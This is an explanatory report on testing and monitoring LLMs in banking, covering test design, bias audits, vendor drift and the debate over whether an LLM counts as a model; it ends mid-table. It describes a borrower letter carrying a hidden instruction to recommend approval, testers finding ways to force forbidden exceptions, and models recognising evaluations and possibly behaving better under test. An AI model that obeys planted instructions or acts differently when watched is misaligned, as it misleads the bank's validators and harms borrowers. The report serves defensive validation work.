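Loan recommendations can be checked against outcomes, but only after a long wait. If the LLM's training data end in January 2026, loans made the next month won't have a full 24-month record until February 2028, by which time the developer may have retired that version. Replaying old applications avoids the wait, but it can make the LLM look far better at predicting default than it is, because the training data may reveal what happened later. For a restaurant owner's application from 2022, the data may include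 news reports that the restaurant closed in 2023. An ordinary car buyer is unlikely to appear in the training data, but the data may still show what happened to interest rates and used-car prices after the loan. A purchased fraud model raises a similar problem when it looks up information that nobody had at the time of the payment.

The same leak affects public tests. If an exam on financial documents has been online for a year, its questions and answers may be in the training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. The bank's own payslips are better test material as long as the developer hasn't trained on them.

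Challenger models carry over well when the LLM's task is reading payslips. The bank can run older document-reading software on the same 1,000 payslips as the LLM and have staff check those on which the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on 60, and the LLM is right on 45, the software on 10 and neither on 5. Staff have then found 15 LLM errors by checking 60 payslips. The bank still has to sample the other 940, because both systems may have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are more likely if the challenger is another LLM, since developers train LLMs on much of the same public text.

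Bhattacharyya and colleagues particularly want the validator to try simpler methods, so that the bank can justify the extra complexity of an LLM. This is most valuable for loan recommendations, because the bank already has a scorecard to compare with the LLM. Suppose the bank tests both on 5,000 old loans, of which 200 defaulted. The LLM would have refused 1,000 applicants, including 104 of the defaulters. If the scorecard's worst 1,000 applicants include 110 defaulters, the bank has no evidence that the LLM is better, even though the LLM may have an advantage from training data about those years. The bank would then have no improvement in accuracy to justify using a tool that is harder to explain to applicants.

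For complaints, the bank's own staff may be the best challenger. Reviewers can compare the LLM's drafts with employees' replies to the same complaints, without knowing which is which.

### Sensitivity and segments

A validator can test a scoring model by changing its inputs in small, even steps, but text has no equivalent to these steps. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. When testing a language model, the validator therefore has to decide beforehand which edits should change the answer and which shouldn't.

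Bhattacharyya and colleagues concentrate on input changes that shouldn't affect the output, such as swapping in synonyms, adding spelling mistakes or reordering the retrieved documents. For loan recommendations, the most important such change is to the applicant's name. An LLM may associate a name with race or sex, which the bank must not let affect its decision. The validator should also try changes that ought to matter. If halving the applicant's income doesn't change the recommendation, the LLM may not be using the income.

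She can't test every input to an LLM, though she could for a score with only 20. The LLM's output can also vary between runs. Suppose its recommendation changes in 3% of cases when she runs the same file twice. If it changes in 4% of cases after she alters the name, that is probably noise, but 12% would need an explanation. She therefore needs to run the unaltered files repeatedly before she can interpret any other results.

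For some uses, run-to-run variation is also a fault in itself. If the LLM recommends approving a borderline application in nine runs out of ten, two applicants with identical files have an 18% chance of getting different recommendations (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Customers would reasonably call that unfair. In complaint replies, the wording can vary, and the validator needs to check only that the facts and promises stay the same.

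Segment analysis carries over with little change, except that the segments may describe documents rather than borrowers. Suppose the LLM misreads 40 of 2,000 payslips, including 25 of the 150 that applicants photographed with a phone. The error rate is 2% overall, but 17% for photographs and 0.8% for the rest. The bank can send photographs to a clerk and let the LLM read everything else.

Complaints don't come with such labels. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then grouping the texts whose numbers are close. The validator may find a group of complaints about dead relatives' accounts where the drafts are cheerful and wrong. Someone still has to read the cases in each group, because the software finds similar texts but doesn't identify which ones the LLM handles badly.

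### Limits on use and human override

Limits on use matter more for an LLM than for a credit score, because an LLM can do many different tasks. For the payslip reader, the bank can fix the prompt, accept only payslips and restrict the output to an amount and a pay frequency. But employees can ask a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to do thousands of things that nobody tested. The bank can't list every use in advance, so it has to ban the most dangerous ones, restrict what data the assistant can reach, and keep logs so that it can check samples of what employees ask.

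When a model produces a score, staff override a few decisions and the validator checks how those cases turned out. Human review is often the main safeguard for an LLM, and the override rate can be misleading. Suppose the LLM drafts 10,000 replies a month, of which 400 contain a serious error, and reviewers correct 300 of those. The override rate is 3%, and 100 bad replies reach customers. If the reviewers get bored and correct only 50, the override rate falls to 0.5%. A manager watching that rate would think the LLM had improved, although 350 bad replies now reach customers. The bank therefore has to insert known errors into the drafts and measure how many the reviewers catch.

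Bank lobbyists doubt that people are the best check. In a July letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) wrote that firms had found AI overseers more accurate than people in certain contexts. An AI monitor can also read every output, not just the sample that people read. The letter gives no figures, and a monitor built on the same LLM may miss the errors that LLM makes. But a tired reviewer who approves 300 drafts a day is also a weak control. A bank could compare the two by testing them on the same planted errors.

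Agents, which take actions instead of only answering, are harder for people to check. An agent might look up a complaint, decide on a refund, pay it and write to the customer. If a task has five steps, each done correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all five are correct only about 90% of the time. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* warns that one agent's flawed output can become the next one's input. The validator needs to examine the steps as well as the result, because an agent may pay the right refund after opening the wrong customer's file.

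A later override can't undo an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but their conclusion largely follows from their assumption that review can't intercept the action in time. The bank can require approval before the agent sends money abroad, or not give it that ability.

### Should a bank call an LLM a model?

Until April 2026, how a bank classified an LLM determined whether it had to validate the LLM before using it. According to Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), most banks classified Copilot and similar products as productivity tools, which let them skip validation. At least two, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated generative AI by default. The new federal guidance excludes generative AI, but the classification still matters inside a bank because it usually determines which team tests the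 LLM and whether that team can block a launch.

The official definition doesn't settle whether an LLM is a model. The Federal Reserve defines a model by its "quantitative estimates", which fits an LLM that returns a probability of default but not one that drafts a letter. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote, giving novelty as the reason, but they still call them "generative AI and agentic AI models" there. The position is clearer in Britain, where the supervisor's principles cover all types of model, according to slides from the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

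Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, argues that LLMs should count as models. He proposed a six-pillar framework in the *Journal of Operational Risk* in March 2026. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that he would classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and formally validate them before use. He would also require a library of approved prompts and human review, which he calls the most important control against invented facts. He argues that validation identifies the risks that the other controls must manage. Sharma based his classification recommendation on real tests but kept the results confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much his approach would catch.

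The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which represents large banks, argued the opposite in October 2025. BPI called the 2011 guidance "not the appropriate framework" for non-deterministic AI because its validation techniques were "ill-suited" to generative systems, according to a passage quoted in a July letter from BPI and the Institute of International Bankers. According to PYMNTS, BPI blamed the guidance for delays and asked regulators to narrow its scope. In the July letter, the two groups go further and call traditional validation "ineffective" for systems that can give different outputs for the same input.

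Randomness alone is a poor reason to give up on validation. Banks have long valued some securities by simulating thousands of random price paths, and validators either fix the random numbers or check that the results stabilize over many runs. BPI's better argument is that ordinary outcomes analysis doesn't work for complaint replies because they have no single correct answer. That argument doesn't apply to payslips, where only one answer is correct.

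The two sides also agree more than they seem to. The trade groups say banks instead measure AI performance against the objectives of each use, risk thresholds and business outcomes, which is largely outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. An AI head at a global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model," and Sharma agrees that it is difficult in the traditional sense. They still disagree about whether someone independent of the team that wants the product must test it before launch, with the power to stop it. BPI's members would save time and money without that step, so the claim that it doesn't work deserves close scrutiny.

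Another bank lobby group, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), took a different position from BPI in the same month. It asked the government to clarify how existing guidance on model risk and third-party risk applies to banks, nonbanks and their service providers.

Others would manage LLMs mainly through operational and third-party controls. Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks assign AI to specialised model risk teams, while others treat it as an enterprise-wide risk for senior leaders to oversee. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* supports the broader approach. It calls traditional validation before launch "nearly impossible" for tools that vendors keep updating, and argues that banks should concentrate on where outputs go and who is accountable for them. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank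 examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools they can use.

Many LLM failures aren't estimation errors. A model validator has no special skill in stopping an employee from pasting client data into a personal account, or in keeping complaints moving when the vendor's service goes down. But access controls and a named accountable executive won't reveal that an LLM misreads 17% of photographed payslips, so someone has to count the errors. A bank can classify its LLMs however it likes, provided that for each material use, the person counting the errors didn't build the application and has the authority to stop it.

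### What banks do

Banks have often set up committees for LLMs before they had ways to measure them. The best recent evidence is a survey of 44 banks by Risk.net's Risk Benchmarking project for its 2026 study of model risk management. Most had an AI governance committee, but responsibility was fragmented, and the banks were building AI governance alongside their model risk teams rather than inside them. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, also from Risk.net, reports that almost a third had partly automated their testing of generative AI. Few let an LLM that grades other LLMs approve a system on its own.

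Fewer banks check the human reviewers. Only one in five uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI works, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six global systemically important banks that answered use such tools, as do two smaller challenger banks, to track figures such as how many errors reviewers detect. If no other banks use them, about 30 answered the question. Even if those 30 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%. The finding is still worrying because many banks rely on human review to catch invented facts.

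Many banks also couldn't reconstruct what their LLMs had written. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports that about half keep logs mainly for audits or for investigating problems. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, records and reviews every prompt and output. Without logs, a bank that discovers its LLM wrongly promised a customer a refund can't find out how many customers had already received the same promise.

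These percentages give every bank equal weight, but the banks' inventories range from fewer than 75 models to several thousand, according to Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* overview. The survey therefore can't show what share of LLM use goes unchecked.

ProSight found in 2026 that more institutions were recording AI systems in inventories separate from their other models. Separate inventories could hide connections between systems. For example, if an LLM extracts the income that a scorecard uses, and the two sit in different inventories with different owners, the scorecard's validator may not know where the income figure comes from. After holding a roundtable in October 2025 with model risk heads from 10 banks and building societies, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) concluded that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in classification, inventories, monitoring and validation.

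Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026) reports that only 18% of banking executives are sure they could pass an independent audit of their AI controls. This figure probably overstates the problem, because Grant Thornton sells advice on such controls and a cautious executive may hesitate to say they are sure of passing any audit.

Staffing limits how much testing banks can do. Respondents to ProSight's survey, at banks of all sizes, said they lacked the people they needed, and Risk.net found model risk teams taking on more AI work with no increase in resources. A bank with 200 uses of LLMs and enough validators to test 25 a year would need eight years to test them all. It has to test the loan recommendations and the payslip reader first, and accept that for some low-risk uses the only control will be a rule about what employees may do.

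## Testing a large language model for one banking use

A bank that can test only a few LLM applications needs a procedure that one or two validators can follow for a single use. The example here is an assistant that answers loan officers' questions about the bank's lending policy, such as whether overtime pay counts as income. It gets 50,000 questions a month and answers them from policy documents that the bank's software retrieves. The validator tests the whole application because the bank's prompt and documents can cause errors as easily as the LLM can.

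### Defining failure and its cost

Suppose a loan officer asks whether an applicant's overtime counts as income, and the policy counts it only if the applicant has earned it for two years. An assistant that simply answers "yes" has failed, because the officer may approve a loan the applicant can't afford. One that tells the officer to ask the policy team has wasted the officer's time but done no other harm. The validator should distinguish between such results before seeing any output, and estimate a rough cost for each.

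| Result | Share of answers | Average cost | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error: could change a loan decision | 1% | $60 | $600 |
| Minor error, such as the wrong form number | 4% | $5 | $200 |
| Needless referral to the policy team | 5% | $2 | $100 |
| Good answer | 90% | $0 | $0 |

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, combine such figures into an expected loss:

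Expected loss per answer = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + …

Each p is the share of answers with a given result, and each C is that result's average cost. Here the loss is $0.90 an answer, or $45,000 a month. Serious errors cause two-thirds of it, although they are only a tenth of the imperfect answers. Their $60 average cost is based on a guess that one serious error in 100 leads to a $6,000 loss, and the bank should replace it once it has a record of actual losses.

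Referrals need a definition too, because an LLM can hand a case to a person without giving them useful information. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González of Santander gave Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. Of the cases it deferred to a human reviewer, 27% came without enough information to act on. The model deferred few cases, so the percentage is imprecise, but a bank that counted every referral as safe would miss the problem.

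The scoring method can also change the result. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify a borrower and explain why. It sometimes began with "High risk" and then corrected itself to medium risk, the right answer. With that prompt, the model was right every time when they scored the whole response, but not when they scored only the first line. A loan officer might read to the end, but software that copies the first line into a loan file would record the wrong rating.

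### Choosing the cases

Most of the test cases should be real questions from officers. Before launch, the bank can use questions that officers emailed to the policy team over the past year. The validator draws them at random, because she can't estimate a failure rate from questions she picked because they were interesting. She should draw questions individually from the whole year, since 300 questions from the week the bank changed its mortgage rules would mostly be about mortgages. She also removes any question the developers used when writing the prompt.

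Officers may write to a chatbot with less context and more typing errors than they would to a colleague. The bank can capture this in a pilot where a few dozen officers use the assistant for a month but confirm each answer with the policy team before acting on it.

Random sampling will miss rare situations, so the validator writes extra cases for them. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts failures into six categories. The framework comes from clinical research software, but the categories suit a bank.

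| Zhou's category | A test case for the lending assistant |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | The rule is on page 12 and an exception to it is on page 80 |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | An officer asks how to word a refusal so that the applicant won't complain |
| Privacy and security | An officer asks what another customer earns |
| Bias and unfairness | The same question arrives with different applicants' names |
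| Instability under change | The bank updates its policy manual and asks the same questions again |
| Adversarial use and misuse | An officer pastes in a borrower's letter that contains a hidden instruction to recommend approval |

She should also add questions that the policy doesn't answer, because an LLM may invent a rule instead of saying that none exists. She reports the results for the written cases separately from those for the random ones. If 100 of her 400 cases are attacks and the assistant fails 40 of those, the overall failure rate will be at least 10%, but that rate doesn't predict how often the assistant will fail in actual use, where attacks are a much smaller share of the questions.

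### How many cases, and what counts as a pass

If the assistant fails on a share p of questions, the chance that it answers n randomly drawn questions without a failure is:

Chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

The validator can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result still allows:

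Highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

Even if the assistant passes all 300 test cases, its failure rate could still be about 1%, or 500 failures among the month's 50,000 questions. Ruling out a rate of 0.1%, or 50 failures a month, requires about 3,000 cases with no failures. Establishing the right answer and grading the assistant's takes ten minutes per case, so 300 cases take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours.

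A pass mark of no failures is simple, but a good assistant would often miss it. The table shows three pass marks that each rule out a failure rate of 1%, and how often an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.3% would meet each one.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the 0.3% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |

A bank that tests 299 cases will therefore probably reject this assistant. Testing 773 cases and allowing three failures makes the bank much less likely to reject a good assistant, without making it more likely to accept a bad one.

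The validator has to set the pass mark and the number of cases before the test. Otherwise the team that wants the product can argue that two failures were minor, or adjust the prompt and try again. An assistant that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of passing a test that allows no failures in 100 cases. Over five attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 51%, even with new cases each time. Reusing the same cases is worse, because the team can correct the answers to those questions without correcting the answers to similar ones. The validator should keep a reserve of cases that the developers never see.

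### Running each case several times

A bank can make an LLM's answers vary less between runs by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero, but some differences may remain. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites earlier measurements of such differences in hosted systems.

*LLM Output Drift* (2025) compared five models on financial tasks in 480 runs, 16 for each condition. At temperature zero, models with 7 to 8 billion weights were fully consistent, while a model with 120 billion was consistent only 12.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, consistency fell to between 25% and 75% on questions answered from retrieved documents, which is the lending assistant's job. Sixteen matching runs are weak evidence of consistency because, by the formula above, a model that deviates in 17% of runs could still produce them by chance.

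Many of these differences are only in phrasing, which the validator can ignore. In one of Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, 50 requests for the best music album produced 50 differently worded answers that named only five albums.

Repeated runs find failures that come and go. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten runs have a 65% chance of finding it. But repeated runs are a poor substitute for more questions, because a question that fails once is likely to fail again. The formula for the effective number of cases allows for this:

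Effective cases = n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of runs of each case, and ρ is the within-case correlation. ρ is 0 if knowing the result of one run doesn't help predict the next run of the same case, and 1 if every run of a case gives the same result. With 300 cases, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers give as much information as 3,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 545, independent cases. At that correlation, more runs of the same 300 cases can never raise this figure above 600.

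She can estimate the correlation from her own results:

ρ = (c − p) ÷ (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the overall failure rate, and c is the failure rate on a second run among cases that failed the first. If 4% of all answers fail, but 52% fail when the previous run of the same question failed, then ρ = 0.48 ÷ 0.96 = 0.5. If no answers fail, the results contain no information about the correlation, so the cautious choice is to claim only 300 cases.

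### Rewording the question

Officers will ask the same thing in many ways, so the validator should also reword a sample of the cases without changing the facts. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's borrower experiment, the applicant earned €60,000 a year, paid €24,000 of it on debts and had missed no payments. The prompt included the rules, under which debt payments at 40% of income mean medium risk. They asked for the applicant's risk level in five wordings and at three temperatures, 100 times each.

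The results depended strongly on the prompt's wording, and the errors classed the borrower as high-risk. Telling the model to review the ratio didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. The 1,500 runs all concern one borrower and one small model, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for loan files in general. They do show that a prompt that looks more careful may not produce more accurate answers.

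To measure how far an answer shifts, they use the total variation distance, among other measures:

Distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Each p is the share of runs that give a particular answer under the original wording, and each q is that answer's share under the new wording. If the model answers "medium" in 90 runs and "high" in 10, and a new wording changes this to 70 and 30, the distance is 0.20. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two wordings produce no answers in common. A large distance can reflect an improvement, so the validator has to check which answers became more or less frequent.

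How information reaches the model can matter as much as its wording. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model in a separate message that the user disliked a certain album, the model still recommended that album in some runs. When they put the same sentence in one prompt with the question, it never recommended the album in 300 runs. The validator should therefore run her test cases through the bank's actual application rather than paste them into a chat window.

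*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) reports a test on a larger set of cases. Two LLMs rewrote 1,000 complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a third model, Jev, then decided whether each complainant should get money. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the model. Average differences between groups were at most half a percentage point because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so a bank that checked only group averages would have missed most of the inconsistency.

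Some of the rewrites changed a fact. When Priest excluded the suspect rewrites from a sample of 40 complaints, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed 94% as often as before, so altered facts explain little of the disagreement. A majority vote across three standard writing styles lowered disagreement only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González found their older model much more sensitive. When they reversed the order of the fields in a case and softened the language about risk, a third of the decisions changed. They then had ordinary software decide the clear-cut cases by fixed rules, which reduced the share of changed decisions to 26%. The lending assistant could use the same method for questions with a fixed answer, such as the maximum loan on a six-year-old car.

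### Grading the answers

Two people who know the policy should separately grade some of the same answers. If they often disagree, the grading rules are too vague, and the failure rate depends on who did the grading.

For thousands of answers, the bank may use another LLM as a grader, but it then has to measure the grader's own errors. Suppose staff check a sample and find that the grader catches 80% of failures (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of good answers (its specificity). It reports that 6% of the assistant's answers failed. The true rate is:

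True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%. Of 1,000 answers, the grader flagged 60, of which about 31 were real failures and 29 were good answers. It missed about eight other failures.

The correction is more precise when staff measure the grader's specificity on a larger sample. If they measured the 97% on 200 good answers, of which the grader wrongly flagged six, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, and the assistant's failure rate anywhere from zero to about 6%. With 2,000 good answers and 60 wrong flags, the range for the failure rate narrows to roughly 2.8% to 4.8%.

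Having staff review every flagged answer removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the grader catches 80% of failures and none of its flags in 300 cases proves to be real, the highest plausible rate is:

Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × sensitivity)

That is 1.25%, or 625 failures a month instead of 500.

Planted errors can make a grader look better than it is. Priest asked two newer LLMs, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, to check whether rewriting had changed any important fact. They caught 99% and 98% of the changes planted to test them. Of the ordinary rewrites, one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, and they rarely flagged the same ones, with agreement of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planted changes were large, such as adding a documented bank error, and real mistakes are often subtler. A validator should therefore measure the grader on failures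 the assistant has actually made, once she has found enough of them.

### Reporting by segment

The validator reports results by type of question. She usually oversamples rare types, because a random sample of 300 questions would include only about six of a type that makes up 2% of traffic.

| Segment | Share of traffic | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 50% | 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
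| Mortgages | 35% | 150 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Small business loans | 13% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Construction loans | 2% | 100 | 14 | 14.0% |

The assistant failed 23 of the 500 cases, or 4.6%, but that figure gives construction loans ten times their real weight. To estimate the rate for the whole bank, she multiplies each segment's failure rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

Overall rate = (0.50 × 0.7%) + (0.35 × 2.0%) + (0.13 × 5.0%) + (0.02 × 14.0%) = about 2.0%

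Both the 2% and the 14% belong in the report. The bank could launch the assistant for some products and send construction loan questions to the policy team. The margins of error matter too. One failure in 150 car loan questions is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 3.7%, so the bank can't yet claim that this segment meets a 1% standard. If the validator had tested only 30 construction loan questions and found no failures, the true rate could still have been almost 10%.

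### Changing the applicant's name

Officers will sometimes mention an applicant's name, and the bank has to know whether the name affects the model's answer. The best evidence on this comes from audits in which researchers ask LLMs for mortgage recommendations and change only the applicant's apparent race.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) combined each of 1,000 real applications with two races and three credit scores to make 6,000 prompts for GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated the test with less direct signals of race, and with an added instruction to "use no bias".

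| What the prompt contained | Approval gap for Black applicants | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's race | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| A name that suggests race | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| A city with many or few Black residents | Not statistically significant | 0.06 points higher |
| The applicant's race and the "no bias" instruction | None detected | 0.14 points higher |

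All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants when the prompt stated their race. The gaps were wider for applicants with low credit scores. The models were the leading ones of early 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

Newer audits mostly find no such gap. In May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Google's Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. They work at the Bank of England but write in a personal capacity. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. It approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant in 10. For paired results like these, a validator can calculate the gap and its margin of error as follows:

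Gap = (b − c) ÷ n, with a margin of 1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

With b = 12, c = 10 and n = 1,500, the gap is 0.13 points, give or take 0.61. This rules out a gap as large as the 1.3 points that Bowen and colleagues found with names, at least for this model and prompt.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports a broader audit, which sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models were asked to rate, approve or rank applicants with different names in lending, hiring and medical triage. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons showed a reliable difference. However, the lending test used only 12 basic applications, and its ranking results were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic trait helped or hurt, so a bank that asks an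 LLM to rank applicants should shuffle their order.

The two newer audits don't show that developers have solved the problem. Both relied on names, which had much weaker effects than stated race even in 2024, and they used different applications from Bowen and colleagues. A clean result also applies only to the instructions tested. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second LLM search for instructions that would disadvantage Black applicants without mentioning race. When told to favour people with an established professional background, the model approved 15.6% of applicants with white names but only 7.8% of those with Black names. In the worst case, when it was told to consider names and regions, the rates were 37.6% and 10.0%. A bank's policy manual might contain phrases like the one about professional background, so the validator has to run the audit with the bank's documents in place.

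The validator can borrow from the design of *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit of 24 model configurations. Its protocol uses several names for each group, counts cases instead of runs, and measures how much answers vary when nothing has changed. It also states the smallest gap the test could detect and treats each deployed configuration separately. If each question is asked in two versions, the smallest gap the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(b + c) ÷ n, where n is the number of questions and b + c is the number whose two answers differ. If 3% of the pairs differ, a test with 300 questions can detect a gap of 2.8 percentage points. To detect a gap of 1.3 points, the bank needs about 1,500 questions.

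### What public benchmarks are good for

Before doing any of this, the bank has to choose which LLMs to test, and public benchmarks can help. One of the more relevant is AA-Omniscience, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced to measure whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers.

Models differ widely in how often they guess. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while the newer GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51%. A bank that wants an assistant to say "the policy doesn't cover this" has reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra of the two for its shortlist. But the rate leaves out how many questions a model gets right, and the share of all answers that are wrong depends on both:

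Wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × guessing rate

A model that answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest gives wrong answers to 17.5% of all questions. A model that answers 20% correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the rest gives wrong answers to only 8%, but leaves 72% unanswered. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few banks would want to use for difficult questions, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis.

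The scores also go out of date quickly, because a developer's next model can have a very different rate. Above all, the benchmark tests what a model remembers about the world, while the lending assistant has to read the bank's own documents. The two abilities may be related, but nobody can work out one rate from the other. The validator can instead ask the assistant 100 questions that the bank's policy doesn't answer and count how often it invents a rule.

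### Rare failures and hostile users

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to measure. To show that the assistant makes a certain error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, the validator would need about 30,000 cases without that error, which would take 5,000 hours of work. A random sample may also miss rare situations entirely. If one question in 2,000 concerns borrowers on active military duty, who have special legal protections, there is an 86% chance that a sample of 300 won't include any. The validator can write cases for the rare situations she anticipates, but those tests don't give an overall error rate or cover situations nobody anticipated.

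Hostile users cause a different problem, because they look for questions that make the assistant fail. If an attack works once in 200 attempts on average, someone who tries it 500 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Even without an attack, an officer who is paid by the loan can reword her question until the assistant says yes. In Priest's test, at least one of the 36 styles changed the decision about money for 15% of complaints with one GPT model and 23% with the other.

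The bank should therefore report the effort and findings of hostile testing instead of a failure rate. For example, it could report that two testers spent 40 hours, found three ways to make the assistant approve a forbidden exception, and failed to find a fourth after the bank fixed those. For the most damaging outcomes, the bank needs a control that doesn't depend on the LLM, such as lending software that blocks the exception until a manager signs.

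### Models that recognise a test

An LLM may behave better when its input looks like a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, describes increased signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the bank will underestimate its failure rate, and more test cases of the same kind won't correct the estimate.

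Vohra and Ravikiran tested directly whether models recognize fairness tests. They showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request had been for. When the request compared identical applicants under different names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time in their own words and 100% of the time when choosing from a list. When the applicants also differed in quality, as real ones do, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned a fairness test. From the list, the models chose that answer for 70% of these requests, but also for 74% of similar requests with no demographic comparison. The list evidently suggested the answer, so a bank that asks its LLM whether it noticed a test should let it answer in its own words.

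The models ranked applicants as equal every time, both when they were identical and when they differed only in a hobby. The ties may therefore reflect only the applicants' similarity, not the models' recognition of a test. The audit is strong evidence that models can recognise an obvious test, but much weaker evidence that they change their decisions because of it.

Testing with questions that officers have already typed, including their abbreviations and typing errors, removes most of the clues that a question is a test. The validator should send each one through the live application in its own session, with the same prompt and tools that officers use. To test the effect of a name, the validator can change the name in a real question and run the two versions in separate sessions, so that the model never processes them together.

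Some clues that the model is being tested may remain. A replayed question can refer to an interest rate that is months out of date, and a test copy of the bank's systems may contain customers with no transaction history. Grading a random sample of the answers that officers actually receive avoids these clues, but an officer may already have acted on a wrong answer by the time it is graded. Real traffic also contains few attacks and few of the rare cases that worry the bank most, so the validator still has to invent those, and they may show signs of being invented.

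## Monitoring a vendor model after approval

A validation result describes a model as it was when the validator tested it. Suppose a bank approves its lending assistant in March with a failure rate of 2%, and by September loan officers are complaining about wrong answers. The officers may be asking harder questions, or the developer may have replaced the LLM or be running the same one on faulty servers. The LLM could also suddenly become unavailable.

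| Cause | What the bank sees | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's customers change | More applicants with low scores, or more questions on hard topics | Compare the current mix with the mix at approval |
| The vendor releases a new version | A notice, a new version name or a change in the style of the answers | Run both versions on the same cases |
| The vendor changes how it runs the same version | Often nothing, because the name stays the same; perhaps more complaints from staff | Rescore fixed files or rerun fixed prompts on a schedule |
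| The vendor or a government withdraws the model | A retirement notice or, without warning, error messages | Keep a calendar of retirement dates and send an automatic test request every few minutes |

In their April guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe monitoring mainly as a response to changes outside the model, in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions. They mention changes to the model itself only as one factor in how often a bank validates. If a model deteriorates, they suggest an overlay (a correction to its output), an adjustment or redevelopment. A bank can add an overlay to a vendor model, but it has to ask the vendor to redevelop the model.

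### When the bank's customers change

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of scores has moved since approval. For each score band, the validator calculates:

Contribution = (share now − share at approval) × ln(share now ÷ share at approval)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band contributes zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen. The PSI is the sum of the contributions from all the bands.

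| Score band | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
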